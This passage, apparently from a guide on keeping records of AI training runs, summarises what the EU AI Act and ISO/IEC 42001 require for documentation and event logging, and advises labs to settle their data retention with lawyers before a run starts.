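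### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, with some exemptions for open models. It also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically while in use. These provisions don't require a record of each tool or grader call during training, but such records would help a provider show that its documentation is accurate.

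ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, includes controls on event logs and on where data comes from. It leaves the details to each organisation, so a certificate doesn't show that a lab could trace a faulty reward. Laws, contracts and industry rules may require more. Before the run starts, a lab should settle with its lawyers what it must keep and what it must delete, because it can't recover a response it didn't store.
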